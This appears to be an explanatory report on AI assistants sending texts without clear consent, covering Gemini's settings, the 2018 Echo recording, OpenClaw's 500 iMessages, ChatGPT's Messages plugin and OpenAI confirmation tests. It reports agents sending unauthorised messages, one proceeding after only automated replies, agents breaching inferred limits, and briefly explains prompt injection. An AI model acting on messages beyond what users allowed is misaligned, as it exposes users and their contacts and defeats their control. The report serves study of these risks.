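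Gemini can also get contact details through a connected app. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Contacts as an app that some users can connect to Gemini, and includes contact information from the phone as well as the online address book. Denying the Contacts permission may still keep Gemini from finding people whose numbers are stored only on the phone, so it is useful in addition to denying the SMS permission but is a poor substitute for it.

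### Messages that do not need the SMS permission

Denying the Google app the SMS permission does not stop Gemini from contacting people in other ways. WhatsApp messages don't travel by SMS, so Gemini's access to WhatsApp has to be turned off separately. Gemini can also reply to notifications through Utilities. The messaging app that showed the notification sends those replies, so the Google app should not need the SMS permission for them.

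The settings below, from Google's help pages and Cluley, close the main remaining routes.

| Route | What to change | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Disconnect WhatsApp in Connected Apps | Messages and calls through WhatsApp by asking Gemini |
| Replies from notifications | Turn off notification access for Google in Android's special app access menu | Having Gemini read notifications aloud or answer them |
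| Phone calls | Disconnect Phone, or deny the Google app the Phone permission | Calls by asking Gemini |
| Messages and calls from a locked phone | Turn off "Make calls and send messages without unlocking" in Gemini's settings | Calls and texts through Gemini without unlocking the phone |

The row on phone calls is relevant to the Korean user who said that Gemini tried to call the National Human Rights Commission, because denying SMS access would not have blocked a call.

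Disconnecting Utilities would also stop replies from notifications, but the user would lose alarms, timers, the torch and media controls. Turning off notification access is better for most people, because Google says the rest of Utilities works without it.

People who moved from Google Assistant should check the lock-screen setting even if they had already restricted Assistant. Google warns that Assistant's settings, including those for the lock screen, do not apply to apps connected to Gemini.

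Screen automation, which lets Gemini tap through other apps, has a separate permission with the options "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". By June 2026 Google offered it in Korea on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, though only in English. It doesn't work on apps available as Connected Apps, so it shouldn't be able to send texts through Messages after the user disconnects it, but it could send a message in another app.

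A user who never wants Gemini to send messages to anyone can deny it SMS permission, disconnect WhatsApp, turn off notification access and set screen automation to "Do not allow". Gemini can still draft messages with all four settings in place.

### The July 2025 change

Until July 2025, users could also stop Gemini from texting by turning off Gemini Apps Activity, the setting that saves their chats. As 9to5Google explains, turning it off had the side effect of blocking Gemini from using Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities. Users therefore had to let Google save their chats if they wanted to set a timer with Gemini.

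Google began emailing users on June 24, 2025 to tell them that from July 7, Gemini would help them use the four apps "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off". Google told them in the email that they could turn the features off on an apps settings page, but not where to find it. According to Android Authority's *You're not alone* (2025), the link in the email reportedly led to a general privacy page that did little to explain the change.

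Most of the criticism was about the access being on by default. Laptop Mag's *Google Gemini is about to control your messages and calls* complained that the new access came with no prompt or opt-in, and that users who didn't know to look for the switches would never learn they were on. Gizmodo's *Google to Gemini Users* argued that default access to such important apps might be "a bridge too far" for people who worry about privacy. TechRadar's *Google Gemini can now read your WhatsApp chats without you knowing* (2025) reports that Tuta, an encrypted email service, wanted companies stopped from "quietly opting users into new features".

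Some critics overstated what Google had changed. Malwarebytes' *No thanks* (2025) told readers that Google was allowing the access "regardless of your previous settings". But Google's email, which TechRadar quotes, also promised that features users had already turned off would stay off. The change overrode the activity setting's effect but not the separate switches for each app. Laptop Mag told readers they couldn't opt out, although the same article later explained how to do so.

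Google answered that the update was "good for users" because they could now send messages, make calls and set timers without having their chats reviewed or used to improve its AI models. It added that users could disconnect the apps at any time. 9to5Google also called the change an improvement.

This is mostly convincing as an answer about data. People no longer had to choose between a basic phone assistant and a private one. But the promise about review was a little too broad, or at least easy to misread. By October 2026, Google stated that human reviewers could still help check chats for safety and security when the setting was off.

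It is weaker as an answer about actions. For someone who had turned off the activity setting and never touched the switches for individual apps, Gemini went from being unable to send texts to being able to. The only notice Google is known to have given was an email, and the user didn't have to agree to anything. Such a user could reasonably have believed that Gemini couldn't text anyone.

There is no evidence that this happened to A or to the user in the manager case. Google saves activity by default, so both may well have had the setting on all along, in which case the change made no difference to them. But by January 2026, turning the setting off would not have protected A.

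### The settings in late 2026

The July 2025 rule was still in force in October 2026, so the four apps still worked on Android phones even when Keep Activity, the renamed activity setting, was turned off. According to Google's instructions from June, Messages was still on by default, though some people who had moved from Google Assistant with a setting called Personal Results turned off might have to connect it themselves.

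*Gemini's big UI cleanup gets ready for a settings overhaul* (Schenck, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Google was working on a new layout for Gemini's settings and planned to move some options to new screens. This could change the route to Connected Apps and the lock-screen options, but it should not affect the SMS permission, which is in Android's own settings.

Keep Activity also affects what a user can include when reporting an unwanted text. Workalizer advises reporting it through "Send feedback" in the Gemini app, with the box for system logs ticked. With Keep Activity off, Google stores chats for only 72 hours, and a feedback report includes only the last 24 hours of them. A user who waits two days may therefore send a report without the relevant conversation. Google's staff may read the attached chats, and Google can keep them for up to three years, so someone whose medical news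 has just gone to a manager may be reluctant to share it further by filing a report.

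## The Amazon Echo that sent a couple's conversation to a contact in 2018

In May 2018, a couple in Portland, Oregon, learned that their Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, had recorded them talking at home and sent the recording to someone in their contacts. Amazon had designed Alexa, the Echo's voice assistant, to ask before sending a message. The company checked its logs and concluded that Alexa had asked, but had mistaken the couple's conversation for answers.

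### The phone call from Seattle

The Seattle television station KIRO 7 first reported the story on May 24, 2018. The wife, who gave only her first name, Danielle, had Amazon devices in every room to control the heating, lights and security. About two weeks earlier, one of her husband's employees had phoned from Seattle, 176 miles away, and told the couple to unplug the devices, saying they were being hacked. He had received recordings from inside their house. Her husband didn't believe him until he mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors.

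The employee sent the recording back, and Danielle listened to it. She unplugged all the devices and phoned Amazon repeatedly. She said an Amazon engineer told her that the logs matched her description, apologised about 15 times in half an hour, and explained that the device had guessed what the couple were saying.

A similar case had occurred in Cary, North Carolina. Rob Signore told WRAL TechWire that his insurance agent had called about a message from Alexa that "you probably didn't want me to hear". WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* dates the incident to 2017 and gives the recording's length as 20 seconds.

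### Amazon's explanation, one phrase at a time

Amazon published its explanation on the day the story broke. In a letter to US senators Jeff Flake and Chris Coons that July, Amazon (2018) repeated the explanation and described how the speaker works.

The first error was that the Echo woke up at a word that sounded like "Alexa". Until it detects this "wake word", the speaker keeps only about a second of sound, which it constantly overwrites, and compares it with the sound pattern of the word. It does not transcribe the speech, as Amazon explained in a second letter in 2019, so it cannot use the rest of the sentence to tell whether anyone is addressing it. When the pattern matches, the speaker streams the sound to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again. If Amazon already used this second check in May 2018, the word passed both. A word that wrongly passes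 the first check is more likely to pass the second, because both programs analyse the same sound.

The servers then transcribed the speech that followed and interpreted it as a request to send a message. Amazon has not published the words that caused this. This step is the hardest to imagine in a conversation about floors, although people discussing building work sometimes talk about messaging a builder.

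Alexa then asked aloud, "To whom?" This was the correct response to a request that named nobody, but it made the next mistake easier. When Alexa needs more information, it listens for a reply without requiring the wake word again. The couple's conversation had to pass the wake-word check only once, and after that anything they said could count as an answer.

The software then interpreted part of the conversation as a name in the couple's contacts. When a program needs a name from a list, it will probably look for the closest match. People also tend to talk at home about people they know, so names in their contacts are more likely than most to come up. The couple may have mentioned the employee.

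Finally, Alexa asked "[contact name], right?" and interpreted something in the conversation as "right". The word is a poor choice for a final check because English speakers often say it just to show that they are listening. In the letter, Amazon told the senators that Alexa "confirms the action with the customer" before sending a message. But by Amazon's own account, Alexa asked only whether it had the right contact, and did not mention sending anything or play back the recording.

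Amazon did not explain when Alexa recorded the message, which may be why news outlets counted the errors differently. CBS News' *Making Sure Your Amazon Echo Doesn't Send Secret Recordings* counted four, which matches the wake word, the request, the name and the word "right". WHYY counted at least five, perhaps because Alexa must also have mistaken the talk about floors for the message to send.

### Why nobody heard the questions

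Danielle disputed one part of this, telling KIRO 7 that the device had not audibly warned her that it was about to send a recording. The family also did not hear "To whom?", according to Android Authority's *Amazon Echo device recorded and sent a family’s conversation without their consent* (2018). KIRO 7 reporter Gary Horcher said in MyNorthwest's *Is Alexa recording our conversations like Big Brother?* (2018) that both spouses were software engineers who knew how voice assistants worked. They would therefore probably have recognised the question if they had heard it.

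Amazon confirmed to Ars Technica that its explanation came from device logs, but did not explain how the couple could have missed so many spoken questions. Both accounts may be true, because a log can show that Alexa asked a question but not whether anyone heard it.

Moren (2018), in *The story behind the Echo eavesdropping story*, suspected that the Echo that answered was in another room or had its volume turned down. He had two Echos in a small apartment, and the wrong one often answered him. Danielle had devices in every room, so the same could easily have happened in her house. An Echo has seven microphones for picking up speech at a distance, but two people absorbed in a conversation can easily miss a voice from the next room. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it fits the logs and what the couple remembered.

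The Echo also shows a blue light while it streams sound to Amazon, but someone in another room cannot see it. Owners could choose to turn on a tone that marked the start and end of streaming.

### How a rare chain of errors can still happen

An Amazon spokesperson called the problem "very, very rare" (Fortune, 2018). But Moren pointed out that even a one-in-a-million event will happen with so many devices and requests.

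A simple calculation shows how. Amazon has not published its error rates, so all the numbers here are invented. Suppose there are 10 million Echos, and each wakes up by mistake once a month. That makes 120 million false wakes a year. Suppose also that the three later errors have these probabilities:

| Error | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| After a false wake, the software interprets speech as a request to send a message | 1 in 10,000 |
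| It interprets speech after "To whom?" as a contact's name | 1 in 50 |
| It interprets speech after the final question as "right" | 1 in 20 |

If the errors are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, the probability of all three is found by multiplying:

1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/10,000,000

Someone with one Echo would wait more than 800,000 years, on average, for an unwanted message, but the 120 million false wakes each year would produce 12 of them.

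The errors are probably not independent, because the same circumstance can cause several of them. People who can't hear Alexa's first question usually can't hear the second either. Suppose nobody can hear Alexa in one case out of ten. In the other nine, people hear the question and stop the message. In the unheard cases they keep talking, and the software finds a name in what they say one time in five and the word "right" one time in two.

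The average error rates over all cases are still 1 in 50 (1/10 × 1/5) and 1 in 20 (1/10 × 1/2), so an engineer who tested each question separately would see no difference. But both errors now occur in the same tenth of cases, so the probability of getting both is 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 100. Multiplying the averages gives 1 in 1,000, so the true number of unwanted messages would be 120 a year, ten times the first estimate.

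This also limits how much a further spoken question would help. If it had the same error rates as the final one, it would stop only half of the unwanted messages that reach it, because they all come from cases in which nobody can hear Alexa. Simple multiplication would put the figure at 19 out of 20, which is too high. Requiring a tap on the owner's phone would work much better, since Alexa couldn't mistake background conversation for a tap.

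Amazon told the senators that it knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message, and that customers talked to Alexa billions of times a month. This comparison may understate the risk, because most of those requests were presumably deliberate and could not have produced this kind of error. The number of false wakes would be a better basis, but Amazon did not give it. Complaints also leave out owners who never found out, and in both Portland and Cary the owners learned of the message only because the recipient called them. The senators had asked for the number of complaints about improperly interpreted commands of any kind, but Amazon gave a figure only for messages.

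### Comparison with the Korean case

The evidence that something was sent is much stronger for Portland than for Korea. Danielle gave an interview on camera, the recipient knew what the couple had been discussing and returned the recording, and Amazon investigated and confirmed the event. The Korean evidence is little more than A's anonymous account and Google's cautious reply.

Amazon's reconstruction is its own account of logs that it did not publish. Danielle might have been able to check part of it, because owners could listen to Alexa's recordings in the app's history. The recordings could have shown which words the software took for "Alexa" and "right". The news reports don't mention whether she tried.

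The Portland case makes it more believable that Gemini recorded an approval A never gave. It is only a partial precedent because the couple apparently didn't know that Alexa had asked them anything, while A saw Gemini's question and objected to it.

The point about shared causes may apply more directly to A's account, which seems to require two separate errors, an offer to send an imaginary document and a misreading of A's objection. But if Gemini had lost track of what was fictional, that one mistake could have caused both errors, and their happening together would be less of a coincidence.

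Android Authority compared the Portland incident to a pocket dial, a call that a phone makes by accident in someone's pocket. Hardly anyone would think the couple had meant to send a recording of themselves chatting about floors, and the employee who received it immediately assumed that something had gone wrong. The comparison fits A's text less well because the text looked deliberate.

### What Amazon promised and what changed

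Amazon first told KIRO 7 that it was "taking steps to avoid this from happening in the future". In a later statement that day, it said only that it was "evaluating options to make this case even less likely". It offered to "de-provision" Alexa's communications for Danielle, which would have removed calls and messages but kept her home controls working. She wanted a refund for the devices instead, and said Amazon's representatives were unwilling to give her one.

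The Alexa app had no switch for turning off messaging at the time, so other owners had to ask Amazon's customer service to do it, CBS News explained. Moren mentioned one exception, a parental control mode called FreeTime, and called the arrangement "absolutely ridiculous". He also suggested that Alexa should reply audibly whatever the volume setting, which would address one of the two causes he suspected.

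Flake and Coons wrote to Amazon in June 2018 and expected further incidents. According to VentureBeat, they were concerned that the device had "performed precisely how it was designed". Their concern was reasonable, because Amazon had described a system that repeatedly misinterpreted speech and acted on each interpretation as intended, rather than a broken part.

In its reply, Amazon promised to keep improving the accuracy of the wake word and reducing false responses. In the invented example, halving the false wakes would cut the unwanted messages from 120 a year to 60. But it would not help a couple whose Echo had already woken up in another room, and Amazon did not mention any change to the questions that Alexa asks before sending a message.

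Amazon later added a switch to the app that turns off calls and messages on a single device, as described in its *Turn Off Communications for Specific Alexa Devices*. Amazon's *Alexa Calling and Messaging* still lists sending messages by voice as a feature. Amazon does not seem to have announced a change to the spoken check for these messages, though it may have made one unannounced.

The clearest later example of a better check is for email in Alexa+, a newer version of the assistant. Users can dictate an email to a contact, and Amazon's *Using Email to Contacts with Alexa+* tells them to "review the draft and confirm to send". This lets them check the content, which Alexa's question in Portland did not cover. The instructions do not specify whether users have to tap a button or can confirm by voice.

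## Two AI agents that sent iMessages from users' computers in 2026

Around the time of the Korean reports, an American software engineer gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. By his account, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages. That August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a similar ability on Mac computers, and an entry in an OECD database describes ChatGPT as sending messages without users' consent. The OpenClaw case was probably a real fault, but the OECD entry seems to reflect a misunderstanding of a setting that users can choose.

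### OpenClaw and the 500 messages

The developer Peter Steinberger introduced OpenClaw, a free, open-source AI agent, in November 2025. It connects to a language model from another company and adds "skills" such as sending email or controlling the lights. Users can give it orders through messaging services, including iMessage, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI.

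Chris Boyd, who lives in North Carolina, began trying the AI agent OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He first had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning, then gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent over 500 messages to Boyd and his partner, and others to contacts apparently chosen at random.

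According to the headline, all 500 messages went to Boyd, but according to the article, they went to him and his wife, in unknown proportions. The messages to other contacts seem to be in addition to the 500, and Bloomberg does not report how many there were or what any of the messages said.

Boyd granted the access himself, but it is less clear whether he wanted OpenClaw to answer his texts or only to accept commands from his phone. Bloomberg doesn't mention a confirmation step, and Boyd is unlikely to have approved 500 unwanted messages one by one. Either OpenClaw didn't need his approval for each message, or the approval step failed.

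It is also unclear how the messages stopped. *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a longer version of the article in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, covers only what Boyd did later, when he added his own security patches to OpenClaw's code. Because the code is open, he didn't have to wait for Steinberger to fix it, but his patches protect other users only if the project adopts them.

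This evidence is better than A's, since Boyd gave his name and profession, and a software engineer has little to gain by telling the press that his computer spammed his wife. It is weaker than the evidence from Portland because Bloomberg quotes no recipient of the messages besides Boyd and cites no logs. Steinberger's published replies are about OpenClaw in general and neither confirm nor dispute Boyd's account.

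### What may have gone wrong

Boyd called OpenClaw "half-baked" and "dangerous". The security experts in the same article mostly discussed attacks. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer said that OpenClaw meets all three conditions of the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, communicate with the outside world, and take in content from untrusted sources. An attacker can then hide instructions in an email or a web page, a technique called prompt injection, to make the agent send out the owner's data.

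Nothing in Boyd's account suggests an attacker, and an attacker would have had little reason to send hundreds of messages to the one person who could switch the agent off. An ordinary fault requires only the second of Schulz's conditions, the ability to communicate.

A loop seems more likely, though this is a guess. An agent that takes instructions by iMessage has to distinguish them from other incoming texts. If Boyd's agent treated every text as an instruction and answered it, it would have replied from his account when his wife texted him, and again when she asked what was going on. If it also treated its own messages as new incoming texts, it could have continued without anyone writing back. This would explain why the couple received so many messages, and why the other contacts seemed random, since they would be whoever texted Boyd at the time.

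If so, the fault was quite different from Gemini's. A loop can occur even when the model understands what the user wants, whereas Gemini offered to send a declaration of illegal entry because it misjudged what A wanted. A limit on the number of messages per hour would have contained the loop, however the model interpreted the conversation, but it would not have helped A, who complained about a single text.

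Steinberger told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was "simply not done yet" and that no setup was "perfectly secure". He blamed the main security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines, and said the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". Boyd, a software engineer, was surely the kind of user Steinberger had in mind, though he may not have read the guidelines.

Steinberger also rejected Boyd's complaint that he had released OpenClaw too early, saying he had developed it in the open from the start and anyone could take part. That is a reasonable answer to people who choose to install unfinished software, but a poor one to Boyd's wife and contacts, who hadn't installed anything. Steinberger said he had brought in a security expert, but did not mention a change to how OpenClaw handles iMessage.

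Béchard (2026), in *OpenClaw*, advised people to treat the agent like a new employee, with "minimum permissions, clear rules and close supervision" until it has earned some trust. That advice fits this case well, because the morning digest required OpenClaw to write only to Boyd's own address. A mistake there would have filled only his inbox, but access to iMessage let OpenClaw reach everyone he knew.

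### ChatGPT's Messages plugin

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search, summarise, draft and send iMessages, SMS texts and RCS texts through Apple's Messages app. It works only in the desktop app on Macs with Apple processors, and only in ChatGPT's Work agent and its programming tool, Codex, not in ordinary chats.

The user has to install the plugin and then grant it several macOS permissions. The Rundown AI's *How To Connect ChatGPT to iMessage (and What It Can Do)* explains three of them. "Automation" lets ChatGPT send an approved message through the Messages app, "Contacts" lets it find people by name, and "Full Disk Access" lets it search the messages stored on the Mac.

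These permissions cover the whole program, so once a user grants them, macOS does not require approval for each text. Any check on individual messages has to come from ChatGPT's own software.

By default, OpenAI's ChatGPT sends a message only after the user approves the text and the recipients, according to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026). The user can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat". The second option skips approval for all later messages in that conversation until the user removes the chat from a list in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI warns that this removes the final review before a message goes out, and recommends it only where the user finds the risk acceptable.

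### The claim that ChatGPT sends without approval

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* attributes the problem to a "security flaw" that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. The monitor classes this as an incident rather than a hazard, meaning that harm has occurred and is not just possible.

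An AI wrote the entry's summary and the reason for its classification, and the OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as the OECD's official view. The entry doesn't identify a message, a recipient or a test in which the flaw appeared. It also doesn't mention the option to skip approval, the obvious way for ChatGPT to send a message the user hasn't checked.

Several accounts of the plugin could have led to the mistake. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* says users can approve messages "or you can have them sent automatically", but doesn't mention that automatic sending applies to one chat at a time. In *ChatGPT darf jetzt iMessages lesen und verschicken*, written for a German technology site, Ben (2026) says that OpenAI expressly lists sending messages independently as a function. He explains in the next section that approval is required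 by default, which someone who stopped reading early could miss.

Another candidate is a bug that OpenAI disclosed at the launch. Users can give ChatGPT "Full access" for a task, which turns off its approval prompts. Messages may then be unable to show "the confirmation needed to send a message", according to iClarified. If a required confirmation can't appear, the message should stay unsent, which is inconvenient but safer than sending it without approval. A hasty reader, or an AI writing a summary, could still take the missing confirmation to mean that the message is sent without one.

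OpenAI's workaround is to switch the task to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me". The second option's name suggests that software does some of the approving. iClarified does not explain whether that software could approve a text, so it is unclear whether the default holds in every mode.

The plugin's critics would have had good reason to publicise unapproved messages if they had known of any. The security expert Paul Walsh called the integration "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*), but he objected to ChatGPT reading messages from people who had never agreed to it. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout also saw a "significant risk" to private communication, but he thought Walsh went too far in comparing the feature to spyware, since it is off until a user turns it on.

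OpenAI's published answers also concern how ChatGPT reads messages. The company told Sataua that ChatGPT looks at messages only when a request calls for it, and that their contents stay on the Mac unless the user stores the conversation in the cloud. OpenAI does not seem to have responded to the OECD entry.

There is no good evidence that ChatGPT sent a message to a real contact without permission, or that any test showed it could. Someone may have received a text that the user sending it never read, but the most likely reason would be that the user had chosen "Always allow".

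### Standing permission and approval of each message

A user who chooses "Always allow" approves a whole class of future actions in advance. This gives the agent more discretion than approving messages one at a time, when the user can read each text before it is sent.

| What the user approves | Recipient | Wording | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message ("Allow once") | The user checks it | The user checks it | The user decides |
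| Every message to one chat ("Always allow sending to this chat") | The user chose it earlier | The agent decides | The agent decides |
| Messaging in general, as Boyd seems to have done | The agent decides | The agent decides | The agent decides |

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists requests suggested by OpenAI, including one that asks ChatGPT to check the user's calendar and offer someone a few free times for dinner. The user names the recipient, and ChatGPT chooses the times and wording. If ChatGPT offers the evening of a school concert, a user who approves each message can notice the mistake before the message is sent, but a user who has given standing permission may not find out until the friend accepts.

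Limiting a standing permission to one chat helps prevent messages from going to the wrong recipients. Under OpenAI's rule, an agent could not have sent a declaration of illegal entry to a distant acquaintance without asking the user first, unless the user had already allowed that chat. But a chat can be a group conversation, so one permission could presumably cover twenty people.

The limit offers less protection against a message that goes to the right person too early. Suppose someone allows ChatGPT to write freely to their partner because it sends the shopping list every week. Months later, they ask it to help word a message about separating. The permission is still in force, and if the model mistakes this for a request to send it, nothing else will stop the message. People will tend to give standing permission for those they text most, and a mistake with those people would often be the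 most hurtful.

The case for standing permission is that someone who has approved forty harmless texts in a row probably won't read the next one closely, and an approval given out of habit is not much better than none. Still, even an inattentive user would have noticed Boyd's problem long before the 500th prompt. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney Client Text Message* recommends that lawyers keep approval of each message switched on and avoid texts altogether for highly sensitive matters.

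According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users of other connected apps may be able to choose a compromise setting, "Allow low-risk actions", under which ChatGPT may still ask about riskier actions or refuse to do them. This would be hard to apply to texts because the risk is mostly in the content. A messaging app sends "Running late" and a confession to a border crime in the same way, so software would have to judge the wording and recipient of each message, and could misjudge them.

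The person using the computer may not be the one who gave the permission. OpenAI's *Beheerdersinstellingen beveiliging en naleving voor plugins en apps*, a help page for workplace administrators, lists settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". These may not apply to Messages, which administrators can switch off through a separate control. But if an employer has chosen "Allow all actions" for an app, an employee could reasonably expect a prompt and not get one.

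A user can also tell the agent to ask first. OpenAI's *Complete tasks from messages* recommends having Codex stop before actions such as spending money or confirming a booking. Like a saved instruction in Gemini, this depends on the model following it. Researchers have measured how often agents ask before acting. An approval prompt in the software is more reliable, unless someone has switched it off.

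OpenAI has since introduced a stricter check for purchases. OpenAI's *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian version of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, a November 2026 payment feature. Before an agent pays for anything, the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a method such as a fingerprint or a face scan. The agent therefore can't mistake a puzzled reply in the chat for approval. OpenAI could require the same for texts, but few people would accept it for every routine message. It would be more practical for the first message to a new recipient, or for one that the user hadn't asked the agent to send.

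## Tests of whether AI agents ask before they act

According to Editor J, Google Korea said Gemini does not send messages without the user's prior consent. With so many people using Gemini, that could be true only if its confirmation step almost never failed. Google does not seem to have published a test of how often Gemini asks before sending a text. OpenAI has published such tests of its own agents since January 2025. In the newest comparable results, from July 2026, its agents asked in about 93% of the ordinary cases where they should have and in at least 98% of the most serious ones.

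### Operator, January 2025

Operator was an agent that used a web browser much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes its safety tests. (A system card is a document about a model's risks that a company publishes when it releases the model.)

OpenAI first tested how often the agent made mistakes without safeguards, using 100 prompts like those OpenAI expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly serious: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order. One misdirected email isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that an agent can write to the wrong person while carrying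 out an ordinary request.

OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. The agent's average recall, the share of times it asked when it should have, was 92%. If every task counted equally, the agent failed to ask in about 49 tasks.

Recall does not penalise needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% despite being too tiresome to use. OpenAI did not publish a rate of needless questions alongside recall. By March 2026 it was tracking them, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company checks for.

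OpenAI also estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain the calculation. The estimate seems to depend on users being very attentive. If the agent asks 92% of the time and confirmations alone prevent 90% of the harm, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about, such as a wrong address on an email.

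In OpenAI's published example, a user tells Operator to email someone about a password reset. Operator drafts the email and asks in the chat, "Would you like me to send it?" This is cautious, since the user had already asked for the email to be sent. But the question has the same form as the one A remembered from Gemini, and the model has to interpret the answer.

OpenAI added a "watch mode" to Operator for sensitive sites such as email services, which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This is a strong safeguard, but it removes much of the reason for having an agent, since the user has to watch it work.

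### Later OpenAI models

In July 2025, OpenAI repeated the test for ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, and reported some of the most serious actions separately. The table compares those results, from the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), with later ones from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | General confirmations | High-stakes communications | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
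| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 99% | 100% |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026. OpenAI also called the 91.0% an underestimate, saying that many of the apparent failures were evaluation errors. Even so, the newer rows show no clear progress from one model to the next. The general confirmation rate stayed at about 93% or 94% while the models became much more capable.

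It is unclear which column would apply to a text message, because OpenAI does not define "high-stakes communications" in either card. "Running late" is presumably not one and a confession to a border crime presumably is, but the agent has to recognise that the confession is high-stakes. An agent that had lost track of what was fictional might see the declaration of illegal entry as part of a game and treat sending it as routine. The higher rate would then offer the user little protection.

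Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Since then, it has put the policy in the system message, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's own, and developers who build on the model can adjust it. OpenAI gave faster updates as one reason, since rewriting a message is much easier than retraining a model. It could also have let users make the policy stricter, but did not offer this at launch. Under both arrangements, the model decides when to ask, so it can fail to ask if it misjudges the situation.

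### Messages that nobody authorised

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) comes closer than a confirmation rate does to measuring how many unwanted messages an agent sends. OpenAI gave its models tasks in simulated workplaces with messaging, email and other applications, and counted the tasks that ended badly, including those that ended in "unauthorized external communication". OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution.

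| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% |

These rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use, so the comparison between the columns is more informative. Telling the older models when to ask cut their unauthorised messages by a third to a half. Astra sent far fewer even without the policy, and adding it made little difference. Better judgement about what the user had allowed seems to have helped more than a written rule, although Astra's rate was still 1.4%.

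None of these figures covers what an agent does after it asks and gets an unclear answer, which is the central issue in A's complaint. The nearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release. The institute gave it very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it noted in its written reasoning that the messages were automated.

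Breaking into simulated computers is very different from texting an acquaintance, and Astra often suspected that the situation wasn't real. But much as in A's account, the agent asked, nobody said yes, and the agent proceeded. This makes it slightly more plausible that Gemini misread an objection, which is one of the four explanations of the Korean case.

OpenAI also tested "dots", always-on agents that it launched that September. Dots run on Astra and can contact people by text message and email. In one test, permissions or circumstances changed partway through a task, and dots passed all 17 cases in which the change of permission was explicit. In another, dots had to infer their limits from context over a series of tasks. They moderately breached those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten.

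Dots did well with plain instructions and worse with limits they had to infer, especially as the work went on. A model also has to infer that a user would object to a message by asking, "Why would you send that?"

### Google's rule for models that control a screen

Google documents a different arrangement for developers who use its models to operate a browser, phone or computer. The model receives a screenshot and proposes an action, such as a click. A separate safety system reviews the proposal and can attach a "safety decision". The developer's application then carries out the action or holds it back.

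According to the May 2026 version of Google's *Computer Use*, an application must ask the user before carrying out an action marked "require_confirmation" and must not carry it out if the user refuses. Google's example of a risky action is accepting a website's cookie banner, which suggests a fairly low threshold for asking. A newer version of the page, *Computer use*, also lists a "blocked" category for actions that should not go ahead. The Decoder reported that developers can also use system instructions to require confirmation for specific high-stakes actions.

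Google's safety system only labels the action, and the developer has to write the code that stops and asks the user. An action without a label is treated as allowed. The basic sample program in the May version runs every action the model returns without checking for a label, so an agent built from that sample alone would have no confirmation step.

Google also lets developers switch off some of its safety policies. In June 2026 it added a warning that confirmation requests may still appear after developers do this, and that applications must still handle them (Tech Dev Notes, *Gemini Docs*, 2026).

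This arrangement lets an application require the user to press a button before the action runs, which avoids the risk of misreading a reply. But Google lets the developer choose how to ask, and a developer could bring back that risk by accepting typed answers. The developer also decides what happens if the user refuses. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* suggests either sending the model different feedback or ending the interaction. Ending it is safer for a text message, because a model that continues may propose the same message again.

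Google does not seem to have documented an equivalent rule for texts sent through Gemini's connection to Messages. It may well have built a similar check into the Gemini app, but outsiders can't tell how often that check fails.

### How often people approve

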